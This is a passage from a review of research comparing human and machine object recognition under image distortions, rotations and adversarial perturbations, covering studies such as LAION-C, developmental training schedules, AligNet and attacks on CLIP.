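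Shape bias is also an unreliable measure. When Jaini and colleagues described each category to a CLIP model with eighty prompts instead of one, its shape bias fell from 80 to 57 per cent, although its accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the conflicting texture from the background raised ordinary networks' scores as much as training on repainted images did. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows test images in which the supposed texture contains recognisable shapes.

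Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoided the forced choice by removing shape, texture or colour information separately. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shapes, such as small parts of an object's outline, and that newer designs and training methods reduce this reliance. The original experiment still shows that people and a standard ResNet-50 respond very differently to the same images, but it doesn't settle whether "texture" accurately describes the clues the network uses.

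### Why CLIP erred more like people

CLIP had the highest error consistency of the 52 models, and its accuracy was close to people's. Geirhos and colleagues examined several possible explanations.

The number of training images alone doesn't explain the result. Noisy Student was trained on 300 million images, compared with CLIP's 400 million, and was the most accurate model in the study, but its κ of 0.169 was lower than a standard ResNet-50's. The difference between its accuracy and people's limits how high κ can be, but this probably explains only part of the low score. If people average about 73 per cent accuracy and Noisy Student 83, κ could still reach about 0.7, although the maximum is lower for distortions on which their accuracies differ more.

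Geirhos and colleagues mention that CLIP and Noisy Student also differ in the source of their labels. CLIP learned from web captions, while Noisy Student learned from labels that another network predicted. If that network relied on ImageNet's shortcuts, Noisy Student may have learned to apply them to a much wider range of pictures. That would make it accurate without making its errors more like people's, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

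The researchers tested whether CLIP benefited from cleaner labels, since about 6 per cent of ImageNet's labels are wrong. They had CLIP relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, once with CLIP's top choice for each image and once with its full list of probabilities. Neither version was more robust than a standard ResNet-50. This rules out ImageNet's labelling errors as the main reason for CLIP's greater robustness, but it doesn't rule out an effect of training with captions on a much larger and more varied collection of images.

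The training objective wasn't enough by itself either. A CLIP model built on a ResNet-50 did poorly on almost every distortion, so the objective seems to help only with a suitable network.

This result need not contradict the experiments by Fang and colleagues, who traced CLIP's robustness mainly to its training images. They studied natural shifts and adjusted for standard accuracy, while the Tübingen study compared unadjusted accuracies, mostly on synthetic distortions. OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 is less accurate on ImageNet than an ordinary ResNet-50, so it can lose less accuracy than expected on natural shifts and still score badly in the Tübingen comparison.

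### What 200 milliseconds leaves out

None of the 17 sets contains worst-case inputs, so a model that beats people on random noise could still fail on almost every picture if an attacker optimised the noise against it.

The short exposure also lowers human performance, as the researchers acknowledge. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two labels for computer-generated pictures of rotated objects. With unlimited time, people were 98.9 per cent accurate. Their accuracy fell to 88.4 per cent after an exposure of 150 milliseconds and to 69.8 per cent after 40 milliseconds, close to the 67.1 per cent average of five image networks. Two of Google's Gemini 1.5 models scored 96.6 and 97.7 per cent, close to the accuracy of people with unlimited time.

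About half of the rotated pictures were ones that another network had already got wrong, which could have biased the test against machines. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes an experiment on cropped photographs in which a difference between people and networks depended on whether people or a machine had chosen the crops. In Ollikka and colleagues' test, however, people also did better on the remaining poses, scoring nearly 100 per cent compared with 82 per cent for the best of the five networks.

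The 200-millisecond limit is fair for comparing single-pass networks with the first stage of human vision. But someone deciding whether a machine can replace a human inspector needs to know how well people do when they can look for as long as they like, which the 2021 study didn't measure.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar the distortions were to the models trained on large web collections. Geirhos and colleagues think CLIP is unlikely to have seen many eidolons or cue-conflict images, but more likely to have seen greyscale and low-contrast pictures. Experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that CLIP's success on the sketches, which came from ImageNet-Sketch, may owe a lot to drawings in its training data. People have seen many drawings too, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it leaves open how the same models would do on distortions that are rare on the web. A later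 test set, LAION-C, was designed to provide such distortions.

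## Later laboratory comparisons: unfamiliar distortions and patterns of error

Collections of billions of web images contain many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures, so models that did well on the 2021 distortions may have done so because they had trained on similar ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched the web collection LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found matching pictures. They built a new test set from distortions that people would rarely post online.

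### Six artificial distortions

The test uses ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 everyday categories. Each distortion has five strengths:

- Mosaic: small pictures of similar average colour replace the tiles of the photograph, from 4 × 4 tiles at the mildest level to 28 × 28 at the strongest.
- Glitch: random regions shift sideways and the colour channels slide apart.
- Vertical lines: short, bent vertical strokes replace the original pixels.
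- Geometric shapes: between 150 and 1,000 circles, squares and stars cover the photograph.
- Stickers: between 100 and 1,200 small patches of other photographs cover it.
- Luminance checkerboard: alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid become brighter or darker.

Besides the search, Li and colleagues checked in two ways whether these distortions are less familiar than the old ones. Nearly all the models they tested did well on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C, but their scores on LAION-C varied widely. They also used FID, a measure of the distance between image collections, and found a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

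These checks make it likely that the distortions are rare on the web, but they don't prove it. A distortion can be difficult because it destroys most of the picture, and covering a photograph with a thousand shapes would increase the FID whether or not the training data included similar images. However, Li and colleagues chose the six distortions from a larger pool partly because models found them hard, which should put the models at a disadvantage in the comparison with people.

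### The best models match or beat people

Nineteen students each classified 600 distorted pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, more than twelve times as long as in the 2021 study, and another two seconds to choose a category. They had practised on different distortions and earned a bonus for high accuracy. The researchers tested 58 vision models on the same task. The "best model" in the table is the best of the 18 models with detailed published results. All figures are percentages averaged over the five distortion strengths.

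| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The best models roughly matched the best people on the first three distortions and clearly beat them on the other three, though people did better than every model on the strongest vertical lines. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the best person for each distortion was the best of about six, which favours the models a little. But that can't explain a lead of 35 or 40 points, and the best model also beat the average person on all six distortions.

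The most accurate single model, a large transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5 per cent, compared with 47.0 for the average person. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 54.1 per cent, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 19.9. Training on web images did not guarantee a high score. A mid-sized transformer first trained on LAION averaged 36.4 per cent, while one first trained on about 14 million ImageNet pictures averaged 47.1. The LAION network also divides images into larger patches, so the training data may not be the only reason for the difference.

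At the highest strength, shapes and stickers hide more than nine tenths of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that models then use whatever background remains visible, such as the water around a hidden boat. They also suggest that some models, such as EVA, benefited from being trained to fill in hidden parts of images. That can't be the whole explanation, since BEiT v2, which was also trained this way, scored 43.8 per cent on stickers but only 11.8 per cent on geometric shapes.

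Because the scores were low, Li and colleagues tested whether the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify. They fine-tuned a large transformer on 336,000 photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2 to 93.6 per cent on vertical lines and from 45.2 to 80.6 per cent on mosaics. On the strongest vertical lines, it rose from 19.4 to 90.0 per cent. The pictures therefore did contain enough information, except perhaps those with the strongest mosaics and stickers, but neither people nor the original models could make full use of it. As in the 2018 experiments, a network could far outperform people on a distortion after training on it, but this requires knowing the distortion in advance.

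### Errors on the same images

Error consistency between people and the models on LAION-C ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models on the 2021 data. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Only one person saw each picture, so it is impossible to measure how consistently people fail on the same images or to tell whether 0.4 is low. Differences in accuracy between people and models also limit how high the score can be. On the luminance checkerboard, the best model was right 98.6 per cent of the time and people 53.1 per cent. Even if people had failed on every picture the model got wrong, error consistency would be only about 0.03.

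Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, dealt with part of this problem by comparing distortions that are about equally hard for people. They reanalysed 14 of the 17 image sets from 2021, for which several people had classified the same pictures. For each distortion at each strength, they computed a difficulty score,

Δ = (average logit accuracy on distorted pictures − average logit accuracy on undistorted pictures) / s,

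where s is the standard deviation of people's logit accuracies on undistorted pictures. On undistorted pictures, the average was 2.14, or about 89 per cent accuracy, and s was 0.28. A distortion that lowers people's accuracy to 70 per cent has a logit of 0.85 and therefore a score of −4.6, whether it is blur, noise or low contrast.

A clustering method divided the scores into four groups: almost no effect, moderate difficulty, severe difficulty, and chance-level accuracy. Xu and colleagues left the last group out of their rankings because people's mistakes on unrecognisable pictures are mostly guesses and hardly match.

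They then compared 31 models with people, using error consistency and misclassification agreement. Misclassification agreement covers only pictures that both the person and the model got wrong, and measures whether they gave the same wrong answer, such as "cat" for a blurred dog. To allow for the difficulty of each condition, they divided the average of the two measures by the corresponding agreement between people.

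Models that combine vision and language were among the closest to people at both levels of difficulty. At moderate difficulty, convolutional networks were also closer to people than vision transformers were, although the transformers were often more accurate. At severe difficulty, the transformers were about as close to people as the vision-language models were, and the convolutional networks were much less close. The convolutional networks' low accuracy may explain some of that drop, but they also rarely gave the same wrong answers as people, and accuracy limits that kind of agreement less directly. No model agreed with people overall as much as people agreed with each other, though several came close on misclassification agreement for mild distortions.

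The vision-language models in this study were versions of CLIP and BLIP, not current chat assistants. Xu and colleagues suggest that knowledge from language guides these models towards human-like mistakes, but their comparison can't separate the effect of language from that of the training images. All the convolutional networks and most of the transformers were trained only on ImageNet, while the CLIP models were trained on far larger web collections.

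### Blurring the picture before the model classifies it

A difference in errors could also arise before recognition starts. A network receives all the detail in the file, but the eye's optics blur an image slightly, and when a picture appears only briefly, the early visual system is least sensitive to fine detail.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the 2021 pictures before giving them to a CLIP model trained on LAION, which they did not retrain. The model's error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, closing more than half of the gap to the 0.43 between people. Its shape bias rose from 60 to 96 per cent and its accuracy fell from 78 to 72 per cent, both matching people's. Most of the other models they tested also became more human-like with some blur.

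Imagen, the image generator that had earlier set the record for error consistency at 0.31, shrinks pictures to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying them. When Wolff and colleagues shrank pictures to that size and enlarged them again before giving them to the CLIP model, CLIP's error consistency was 0.35. So Imagen's more human-like errors may have come from its low resolution rather than from learning to generate images.

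Wolff and colleagues chose the amount of blur using the same pictures on which they report the improvement, so 0.37 may be slightly too high. But a filter based on separate measurements of human sensitivity to detail did almost as well, at 0.365, so the improvement is probably not due to a lucky choice of blur. They did not test whether blurring would help as much when the comparison is with people who had longer to look than the 2021 observers.

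### Unusual poses and viewpoints

Turning an object changes its whole outline, whereas distortions such as blur and noise leave its position unchanged. In the experiment by Ollikka and colleagues, five image networks correctly labelled only about two thirds of the rotated objects, far fewer than people with unlimited time. The networks averaged 99.6 per cent on the same objects upright. One of them, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, still fell from 100 per cent on upright objects to 70.1 per cent on rotated ones.

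Rotation also affected people when time was short. With 40 milliseconds to look, they scored 90.2 per cent on upright objects and about 20 points less on rotated ones. With 150 milliseconds, they scored 98.0 per cent on upright objects, and the gap narrowed to about 10 points. This improvement probably comes from feedback within the visual system, because moving the eyes to another part of the object takes longer than 150 milliseconds. With no time limit, people took about two seconds on average.

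People who saw rotated objects for 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the networks, which makes their errors easier to compare. The errors differed. The five networks scored 80.0 per cent on poses that another network, EfficientNet, had classified correctly, but 54.2 per cent on poses it had got wrong. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups of poses. All five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs. At 40 milliseconds, people often mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, which has a similar overall shape. Ollikka and colleagues infer that people relied on the structure of the object and networks on its details.

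The answer options may have exaggerated the difference. Each question offered the correct label and a wrong one, usually EfficientNet's mistake or its second choice, which similar networks would be more likely than people to choose. The study also used only 96 rotated pictures. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for error consistency can be about 0.2 wide, and note that neither this study nor LAION-C reported such intervals.

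Models that answer questions about images varied widely in accuracy on the rotated objects. Google's Gemini 1.5 models nearly matched people, but GPT-4o scored 84.8 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5, and Claude 3 Opus 45.8, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Google may have trained Gemini on more pictures of rotated objects, or even on the test objects, whose 3D models were available online. It has not published enough about its training data to settle this.

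*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) provides more controlled evidence that the kind of training data matters. The task was to find the odd one out among three pictures, two showing the same object from different viewpoints and one showing a different object. Some objects were abstract shapes with no name, so recognising a familiar category was not always possible. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials in total.

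The researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and a perfect result 100 per cent. People scored 78.9 per cent, and DINOv2, a network trained on single images, scored 28.5. A network called VGGT scored 83.0, not significantly different from people. VGGT uses DINOv2 to process each picture, but was itself trained on several views of the same scene, from which it learned to predict depth and camera position. It was not trained on the odd-one-out task.

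Sets that were hard for VGGT also tended to be hard for people. When Bonnen and colleagues sorted the sets into 30 groups by the network's confidence, people's accuracy rose from 63.0 per cent in the group with the lowest confidence to 92.5 per cent in the group with the highest. People also took longer on sets that VGGT could solve only in its later layers. Averaging over groups makes these relationships look stronger than they are for individual trials, and both relationships could partly reflect how hard each set is for any observer.

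Three other networks trained on multiple views did not reach human accuracy, so multiple views alone were not enough. VGGT and DINOv2 were also scored differently, VGGT by its confidence and DINOv2 by the similarity of its internal representations. Still, the gap of more than 50 points between them suggests that networks can learn something from varied views of the same scene that they do not learn from a large collection of unrelated photographs.

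### Multimodal models in 2026

Current assistants that accept images usually recognise objects well in ordinary photographs. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that even older image-description models recognised objects well in a standard collection of everyday scenes. On a harder collection, the older models made fewer recognition errors over the years. Newer multimodal models seldom left out important things they had recognised. They still made recognition errors, and Gemini once mistook a lamp for a second gun.

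Larger gaps remain on tasks that require more than naming an object. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026) reports that multimodal models did 30 per cent worse on tasks involving rotation than on identifying a fixed pose. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 17 tasks, many of which involve scanning an image and counting things in it, such as separate regions. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 10.6 per cent, while Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 per cent and three people averaged 96.1 per cent. These results are only weak evidence about robustness because the pictures were undistorted, but they show that high accuracy in recognising objects does not guarantee high accuracy on other visual tasks.

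People and models also differ in which cases they find difficult. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), both had to find an object whose appearance was inconsistent between two views of a scene. Most models did much better with distant objects than with close ones, by more than 15 points in some cases. People did best at medium distances and about equally well with close and distant objects. But both people and models did better when the object's pose was physically implausible. *DistortBench* (2026), which tests the ability to identify the distortion in a picture, also found a markedly different order of difficulty for people and models. Its human results are rough because they come from three people and a handful of pictures for each distortion.

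### Whether different errors matter

Someone who needs labels for damaged photographs may reasonably care only about how many are right. For that purpose, the accuracy results on LAION-C are good news, and Li and colleagues call them reassuring. A model that is more accurate than people also has to make different errors, since it gets pictures right that people get wrong. Wolff and colleagues calculated that on the 2021 data, the highest possible error consistency with people is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67 per cent. This maximum falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100 per cent, so a perfect classifier would count as completely unlike people on this measure. Different errors can also be useful when a person and a machine check each other's work.

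The opposing argument is that models that make different errors from people use different strategies, which may fail on pictures nobody has tested. If a model recognises a hidden boat by the water around it, it may do badly with a boat on a trailer. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that as networks have reached or passed human accuracy, they have stopped becoming more similar to primate vision, and in some cases have become less similar. They suggest that the networks may have adopted visual strategies that primates don't use. Xu and colleagues add that people's accuracy declines gradually across many distortions, while models may do very well on one and very badly on another. They also think human-like mistakes make a system easier to predict and trust.

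The two sides disagree mainly about whether unusual errors on one test predict failures on another. Neither LAION-C nor the reanalysis by Xu and colleagues tested this directly, and the evidence is mixed. Accuracy on one kind of picture can be misleading, as with the networks that were almost perfect on upright objects but poor on rotated ones. But human-like errors can also be misleading. In the reanalysis, the convolutional networks made more human-like errors than the transformers on moderately difficult pictures, but behaved least like people on severely distorted ones.

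Error consistency is also an imprecise measure of strategy, since slightly blurring the images can raise it considerably without changing the network. A low score is a good reason to look for further weaknesses, but it doesn't show that a model is fragile. A more direct test is to remove a suspected cue, for instance by replacing the background or turning the object, and measure how much accuracy falls.

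## Training that imitates human visual experience or judgement

Children recognise objects in noisy pictures after seeing far fewer images than the largest models train on, so something other than the number of images must help them. It could be the content of what they see, the order in which they see it, or the supervision, meaning the feedback they get on how to interpret it. Researchers have tried to reproduce each of these when training machines.

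### How much a child has seen

In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) estimated children's visual input by counting fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. A five-year-old has been awake for about 99 million seconds and makes about 2.56 fixations a second, which gives 254 million fixations. But a child who looks at one toy for a minute makes about 150 fixations without seeing 150 different images, so they added lower estimates that assume a new image roughly every second, every eight seconds or every minute.

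There is also more than one way to count a model's images. A network that goes through ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs 90 times processes 115 million images, counting repeats. Huber and colleagues suggest comparing the two lower human estimates with the number of different images in a training set, and the two higher ones with the total including repeats. The table makes these comparisons using figures from the study's 2022 preprint, in millions.

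| Observer | Different images | Images including repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 5 | 4–11 | 85–254 |
| Teenager of 14 | 13–32 | 259–779 |
| Adult of 28 | 34–84 | 675–2,024 |
| ResNeXt (ImageNet) | 1.28 | 115 |
| BiT-M | 14 | 420 |
| SWSL | 940 | 978 |
| SWAG | 3,600 | 7,200 |

The lowest human figures are probably too high. They are meant to represent one new picture a minute, but they are calculated using one for every 60 fixations, and a five-year-old makes 60 fixations in about 23 seconds. At one picture a minute, the child would have seen only 1.7 million.

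These numbers are rough, and what a child sees also differs in kind from a model's training images. Toddlers see a few objects very often instead of a million unrelated ones, and they choose where to look.

### Children's recognition of distorted pictures

Huber and colleagues tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults, who completed 23,474 trials. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and the children pointed to one of 16 icons on a sheet of paper. One group saw salt-and-pepper noise covering up to 35 per cent of the pixels, another saw eidolons, and a third saw cue-conflict images.

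The youngest children, aged 4 to 6, did better on distorted pictures than the networks trained only on ImageNet, which were 15 to 30 per cent less robust. The children were less accurate than adults even on undistorted pictures, largely because they had trouble with some categories. For instance, they recognised 36 per cent of clocks, while adults recognised 97 per cent. But relative to each group's accuracy on undistorted pictures, noise hurt the children about as much as it hurt the adults.

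The teenagers and SWAG both averaged about 65 per cent on the more heavily distorted pictures, but SWAG had processed about nine times as many images as the teenagers had, even if every fixation counts as a new image. The exception is BiT-M, which was about as robust as a six- or seven-year-old and trained on 14 million different images. That is close to the number a child of that age has seen, counting one every eight seconds or so. However, BiT-M went through its images 30 times, so its advantage in data efficiency disappears once repeats are counted.

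Children also resembled adults in how they recognised things. The youngest chose shape over texture 88 per cent of the time, and error consistency on noisy pictures averaged 0.36 between people of different ages and 0.13 between people and models. Shape remains a weak point for machines. ntv's *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten* (2026) reports on a study in which more than 200 models had trouble with simple silhouettes.

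The test slightly favours people because Huber and colleagues used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. It also used only two kinds of distortion, which is narrow evidence for calling a child's vision adult-like. In *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, children of 4 and 5 often failed to locate parts of objects in two-tone pictures, even with a cue to what the pictures showed. Many picked a hat-like outline in the wrong place when asked to find a hat.

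The study also doesn't show why children need so little visual experience. Huber and colleagues suggest that the reasons could include better data, assumptions about the world that evolution built in, and replay of stored memories during sleep. They cite one estimate that models would need millions of years of natural visual experience to match human object recognition, so child-like input may not be enough by itself.

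### The developmental visual diet

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast image with little colour. The developmental visual diet is a training schedule that imitates how eyesight improves from there. A network starts on degraded images, which become clearer as it "ages" from birth to 25 years. Its designers fitted curves to decades of measurements of children's eyesight and used the curves to alter ordinary training photographs. The schedule has three versions, and in the middle one, each pass through the training set represents two months of life.

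The schedule changes three things:

- **Sharpness.** Gaussian blur imitates poor acuity. Its width in pixels is σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100x), where w is the image width and x is acuity as a fraction of normal adult vision. For a 224-pixel image, σ is about 9 at an acuity of 20/600 and 0.3 at 20/20.
- **Contrast sensitivity.** A Fourier transform splits the image into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and the procedure deletes the patterns that are too weak for the simulated age. In the middle version, the threshold at birth is about one ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power, and it falls to zero as sensitivity reaches the adult level.
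- **Colour.** Each image is a blend, (1 − S) · grey version + S · colour version, and S rises from 0 to 1 with age.

The designers trained ResNet-50s and other networks on collections of 0.28 to 1.5 million photographs. These networks had a stronger shape preference than much larger models trained on far more data, and came close to the human level. They were also better than large models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at naming shapes hidden in scenes, such as a cat formed by the buildings of a village.

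That second comparison is less impressive than it sounds. The multimodal models had to pick the most likely of 1,000 ImageNet labels, and their instructions didn't mention a hidden shape. A model that names the scene gives a reasonable answer but scores nothing for shape.

The distortion tests compared the diet-trained network with the same network trained normally on the same photographs, not with web-scale models. Across 16 distortions, the diet roughly doubled accuracy at high strengths of noise, blur and bad weather, and raised it three- to fourfold for defects such as pixelation and compression. As blur increased, the diet-trained network's accuracy declined about as gradually as people's.

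### How strong the attacks were

The designers also tested the network with three gradient-based attacks: the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, a version that limits the overall length of the change, and projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps. At the highest strengths tried, the network's accuracy was 40, 32 and 39 per cent respectively, compared with 17, 13 and 11 per cent for the normally trained network.

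These are large gains, but the attacks were very weak. For the first and third, the largest budget was ε = 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one step on the 256-level scale, and a sixteenth of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Saving the attacked picture as an ordinary image file would usually round the changes away. The designers didn't try standard budgets or AutoAttack, so their results are of little use for comparing the diet with the best adversarially trained ImageNet models.

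Three further tests, which the designers call black-box attacks, used Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise. These are closer to synthetic distortions than to worst-case inputs. The diet did better on them than adversarial training and took less than a quarter of the training time. The adversarially trained networks resisted the gradient attacks well but did worse on most ordinary distortions, though not on JPEG compression.

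### Degraded content or developmental order

The schedule changes both which images a network sees and when it sees them. To separate the two, the designers shuffled the simulated ages. The network that followed the natural order developed a stronger shape preference, so order has some effect. But this comparison measured only shape preference, so it doesn't show how much order matters for robustness to distortions or attacks.

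The choice of changes matters as well. When the designers trained networks with only one or two of the three changes, contrast alone produced as much shape preference as the full schedule, and it contributed most to robustness. Blur and colour helped with some blurs and with compression but did little against noise. Fine detail in photographs usually has low contrast, so the contrast step probably removes much of it, as blurring does, but keeps strong edges that blurring would soften.

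Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026), in *Better Models Through Worse Images*, found similar benefits without describing any developmental order. They trained two older networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, on blurred, noisy or bad-weather images from 16 categories. They then compared how much degradation each network and people could tolerate and still recognise a picture. Training on each kind of degraded image brought the networks closer to people. Strong noise worked much better than mild noise, and simulated weather had a weaker effect.

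In their experiment, training on blur also helped with noise, whereas in the developmental diet, blur alone did little against noise, possibly because the blur fades as training proceeds and the network spends less time on badly blurred images. Their result also differs from the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, in which training on one distortion seldom helped with another. Together, these studies provide stronger support for training on strongly degraded images than for showing them in a particular order.

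Ordinary training on web images also makes networks rely more on shape, but apparently more slowly. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed one CLIP model through 65 stages of training. At first the model relied heavily on texture and was easily disrupted by noise, but both weaknesses gradually declined. Networks trained on the developmental diet showed a strong shape preference by a simulated age of 20 months, or about ten passes through the training set.

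### More views of fewer rooms

A child sees the same rooms thousands of times, in morning and evening light and from different heights, while a web collection usually has one photograph of each place. Madan, Li and colleagues (*Improving generalization by mimicking the human visual diet*, 2022) built computer models of 1,288 real rooms and rendered them under different conditions to test whether this kind of variety helps.

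They made five separate sets of lighting conditions, five of surface materials and five of camera heights. For each property, they trained networks on images from one to four of the sets and tested them on the fifth. They kept the total number of training images the same, so any gain had to come from variety. The first two columns of figures show a ResNet-18 given only a crop of the object. The last two show a network designed by Madan and colleagues that also receives the surrounding room, either sharp or heavily blurred. All figures are percentages of objects classified correctly.

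| New condition | One set, object only | Four sets, object only | Four sets, with room | Four sets, room blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 85 | 94 | 98 | 94 |
| Materials | 64 | 89 | 94 | 83 |
| Viewpoint | 63 | 73 | 83 | 76 |

Variety had the largest effect on new materials, a gain of 25 points. New viewpoints remained hard. Blurring the room lowered scores by 4 to 11 points, which is the clearest evidence that context helps. In a second comparison, the paper attributes a ResNet's rise from 64 to 83 per cent on new materials to context. It describes both networks as trained on four sets, but its figures for the network without context match those it gives elsewhere for a single set, so the gain may come partly or wholly from variety.

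Training data also helped most when they varied in the same way as the test data. Varying the lighting helped less with new viewpoints than varying the viewpoint did, and in most cases such a mismatch lowered performance by 10 per cent or more. Cropping, rotating or recolouring the images, or repainting them by style transfer, did not make up for the mismatch. This fits the earlier evidence from sketches and photographs.

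Madan and colleagues then trained networks from scratch on rendered images and tested them on 350 real photographs. Their network scored 69 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the best method that used neither the varied conditions nor the room. The photographs came from the same collection of rooms that the renderings reproduce, so the test shows how well the network transfers from renderings to photographs more than how well it handles unfamiliar places.

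*Improving out-of-distribution generalization by mimicking the human visual diet*, a shorter account by the same group, reports gains of up to 18 per cent with a thousandth of the training data. In the 2022 experiments on lighting, materials and viewpoint, however, the networks had already trained on ImageNet, so the rendered rooms were not their only visual experience. The network that receives the room is also trained to represent the same category similarly under different conditions, which may account for some of its advantage.

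### Learning which things people find similar

AligNet, a method from Google DeepMind and its collaborators, changes the supervision and leaves the photographs alone. Its starting point is that networks may group things in ways people wouldn't, for example by placing lizards near plants because of their texture and background. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, describe three steps:

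1. Take 4.7 million human answers to an odd-one-out task, in which people see three objects and choose the one least like the others. Use them to adjust the representations of SigLIP, a model trained on web images and captions, so that it predicts the answers. This adjusted model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher judge ten million sets of three ImageNet photographs.
3. Fine-tune other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's judgements.

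The teacher passes on its uncertainty as well as its choice. If s(i, j) is the similarity of two images, the probability that i and j are the closest pair among i, j and k is

exp s(i, j) / [exp s(i, j) + exp s(i, k) + exp s(j, k)].

If the three pairs have similarities of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The student learns to match all three probabilities, while a penalty keeps its parameters close to their original values.

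The adjustment raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44 to 62 per cent, out of an estimated maximum of 67. Every student in the robustness tests then improved on ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 points. One student's accuracy rose by a factor of 1.6. If that was also the student that gained 9.5 points, it went from about 16 to about 25 per cent, which is still low. The students also improved on tests where the training and test images show different subtypes of a category. These tests all measured robustness to natural shifts, not to optimised attacks.

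Human judgements may not explain all of the improvement, because a student also learns from a teacher that has been trained on a web-scale collection. Muttenthaler and colleagues included a control in which the teacher was not adjusted to human judgements. For a mid-sized transformer trained on ImageNet, agreement with people on the odd-one-out task rose from 35 to 47 per cent with the unadjusted teacher and to 60 per cent with the adjusted one. About half of that gain therefore came from copying SigLIP. The split may be different for ImageNet-A. One student, a smaller SigLIP model trained on the same web collection as the teacher, also improved, so new photographs can't explain every gain, though copying a larger network might.

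More natural training content didn't produce the same agreement. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested networks trained on ecoset, whose categories reflect what people commonly encounter, and these matched human similarity judgements very poorly. The developmental diet's designers used ecoset too, but they measured shape preference and robustness, not agreement with similarity judgements.

### Small models and overall accuracy

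Most of these experiments are small, which may matter to someone choosing a model for practical use. The rendered rooms contain 13 categories of indoor object, and Parde and colleagues used 16 categories and networks from 2012 and 2014. The developmental diet has been tested on up to 1,000 categories, but a ResNet-50 trained on about a million photographs still recognises a far narrower range of things than a web-scale model does. The diet's designers also report a trade-off between accuracy and shape preference in choosing the strength of the schedule. Even on ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 is well behind the large fine-tuned CLIP transformer in Crabbé and colleagues' comparison.

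This objection is a good reason not to replace a web-scale model with one of these, but it doesn't undermine the controlled comparisons. If two networks have the same design and are trained on the same number of photographs, but one is twice as accurate on noisy images, the difference must come from how it was trained. It is uncertain whether the gain would persist at scale. Billions of training images already include plenty of blur and noise, so a developmental schedule might add little. AligNet is less open to this doubt because its students included a captioning model trained on a collection of about three billion images, and that model also improved.

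## Attack experiments on web-scale models and on people

CLIP loses much less accuracy on sketches and unusual viewpoints than an ImageNet classifier with the same standard accuracy, but it is still easy to attack. Without adversarial training, it gets most pictures wrong after an attacker makes changes that people don't notice, and nearly all of them wrong after somewhat larger changes. This suggests that its advantage on sketches and unusual viewpoints doesn't come from a general stability in how it processes images.

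### CLIP without adversarial training

In an early study, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, attacked CLIP on ImageNet and 15 other datasets and tried several defences. Their public benchmark, *Understanding and Benchmarking Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Foundation Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2023), lists these accuracies, in per cent:

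| Version of CLIP | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 64.56 | 6.57 |
| Standard adversarial training | 18.49 | 10.62 |
| Text-guided training of an added input | 53.00 | 32.00 |
| Text-guided training of the network | 55.97 | 38.18 |

Undefended CLIP kept about a tenth of its correct answers under attack. Standard adversarial training hardly helped and destroyed most of CLIP's ability to recognise categories without labelled examples. Mao and colleagues got better results with a loss that pulls the features of an attacked picture towards the text for its correct category.

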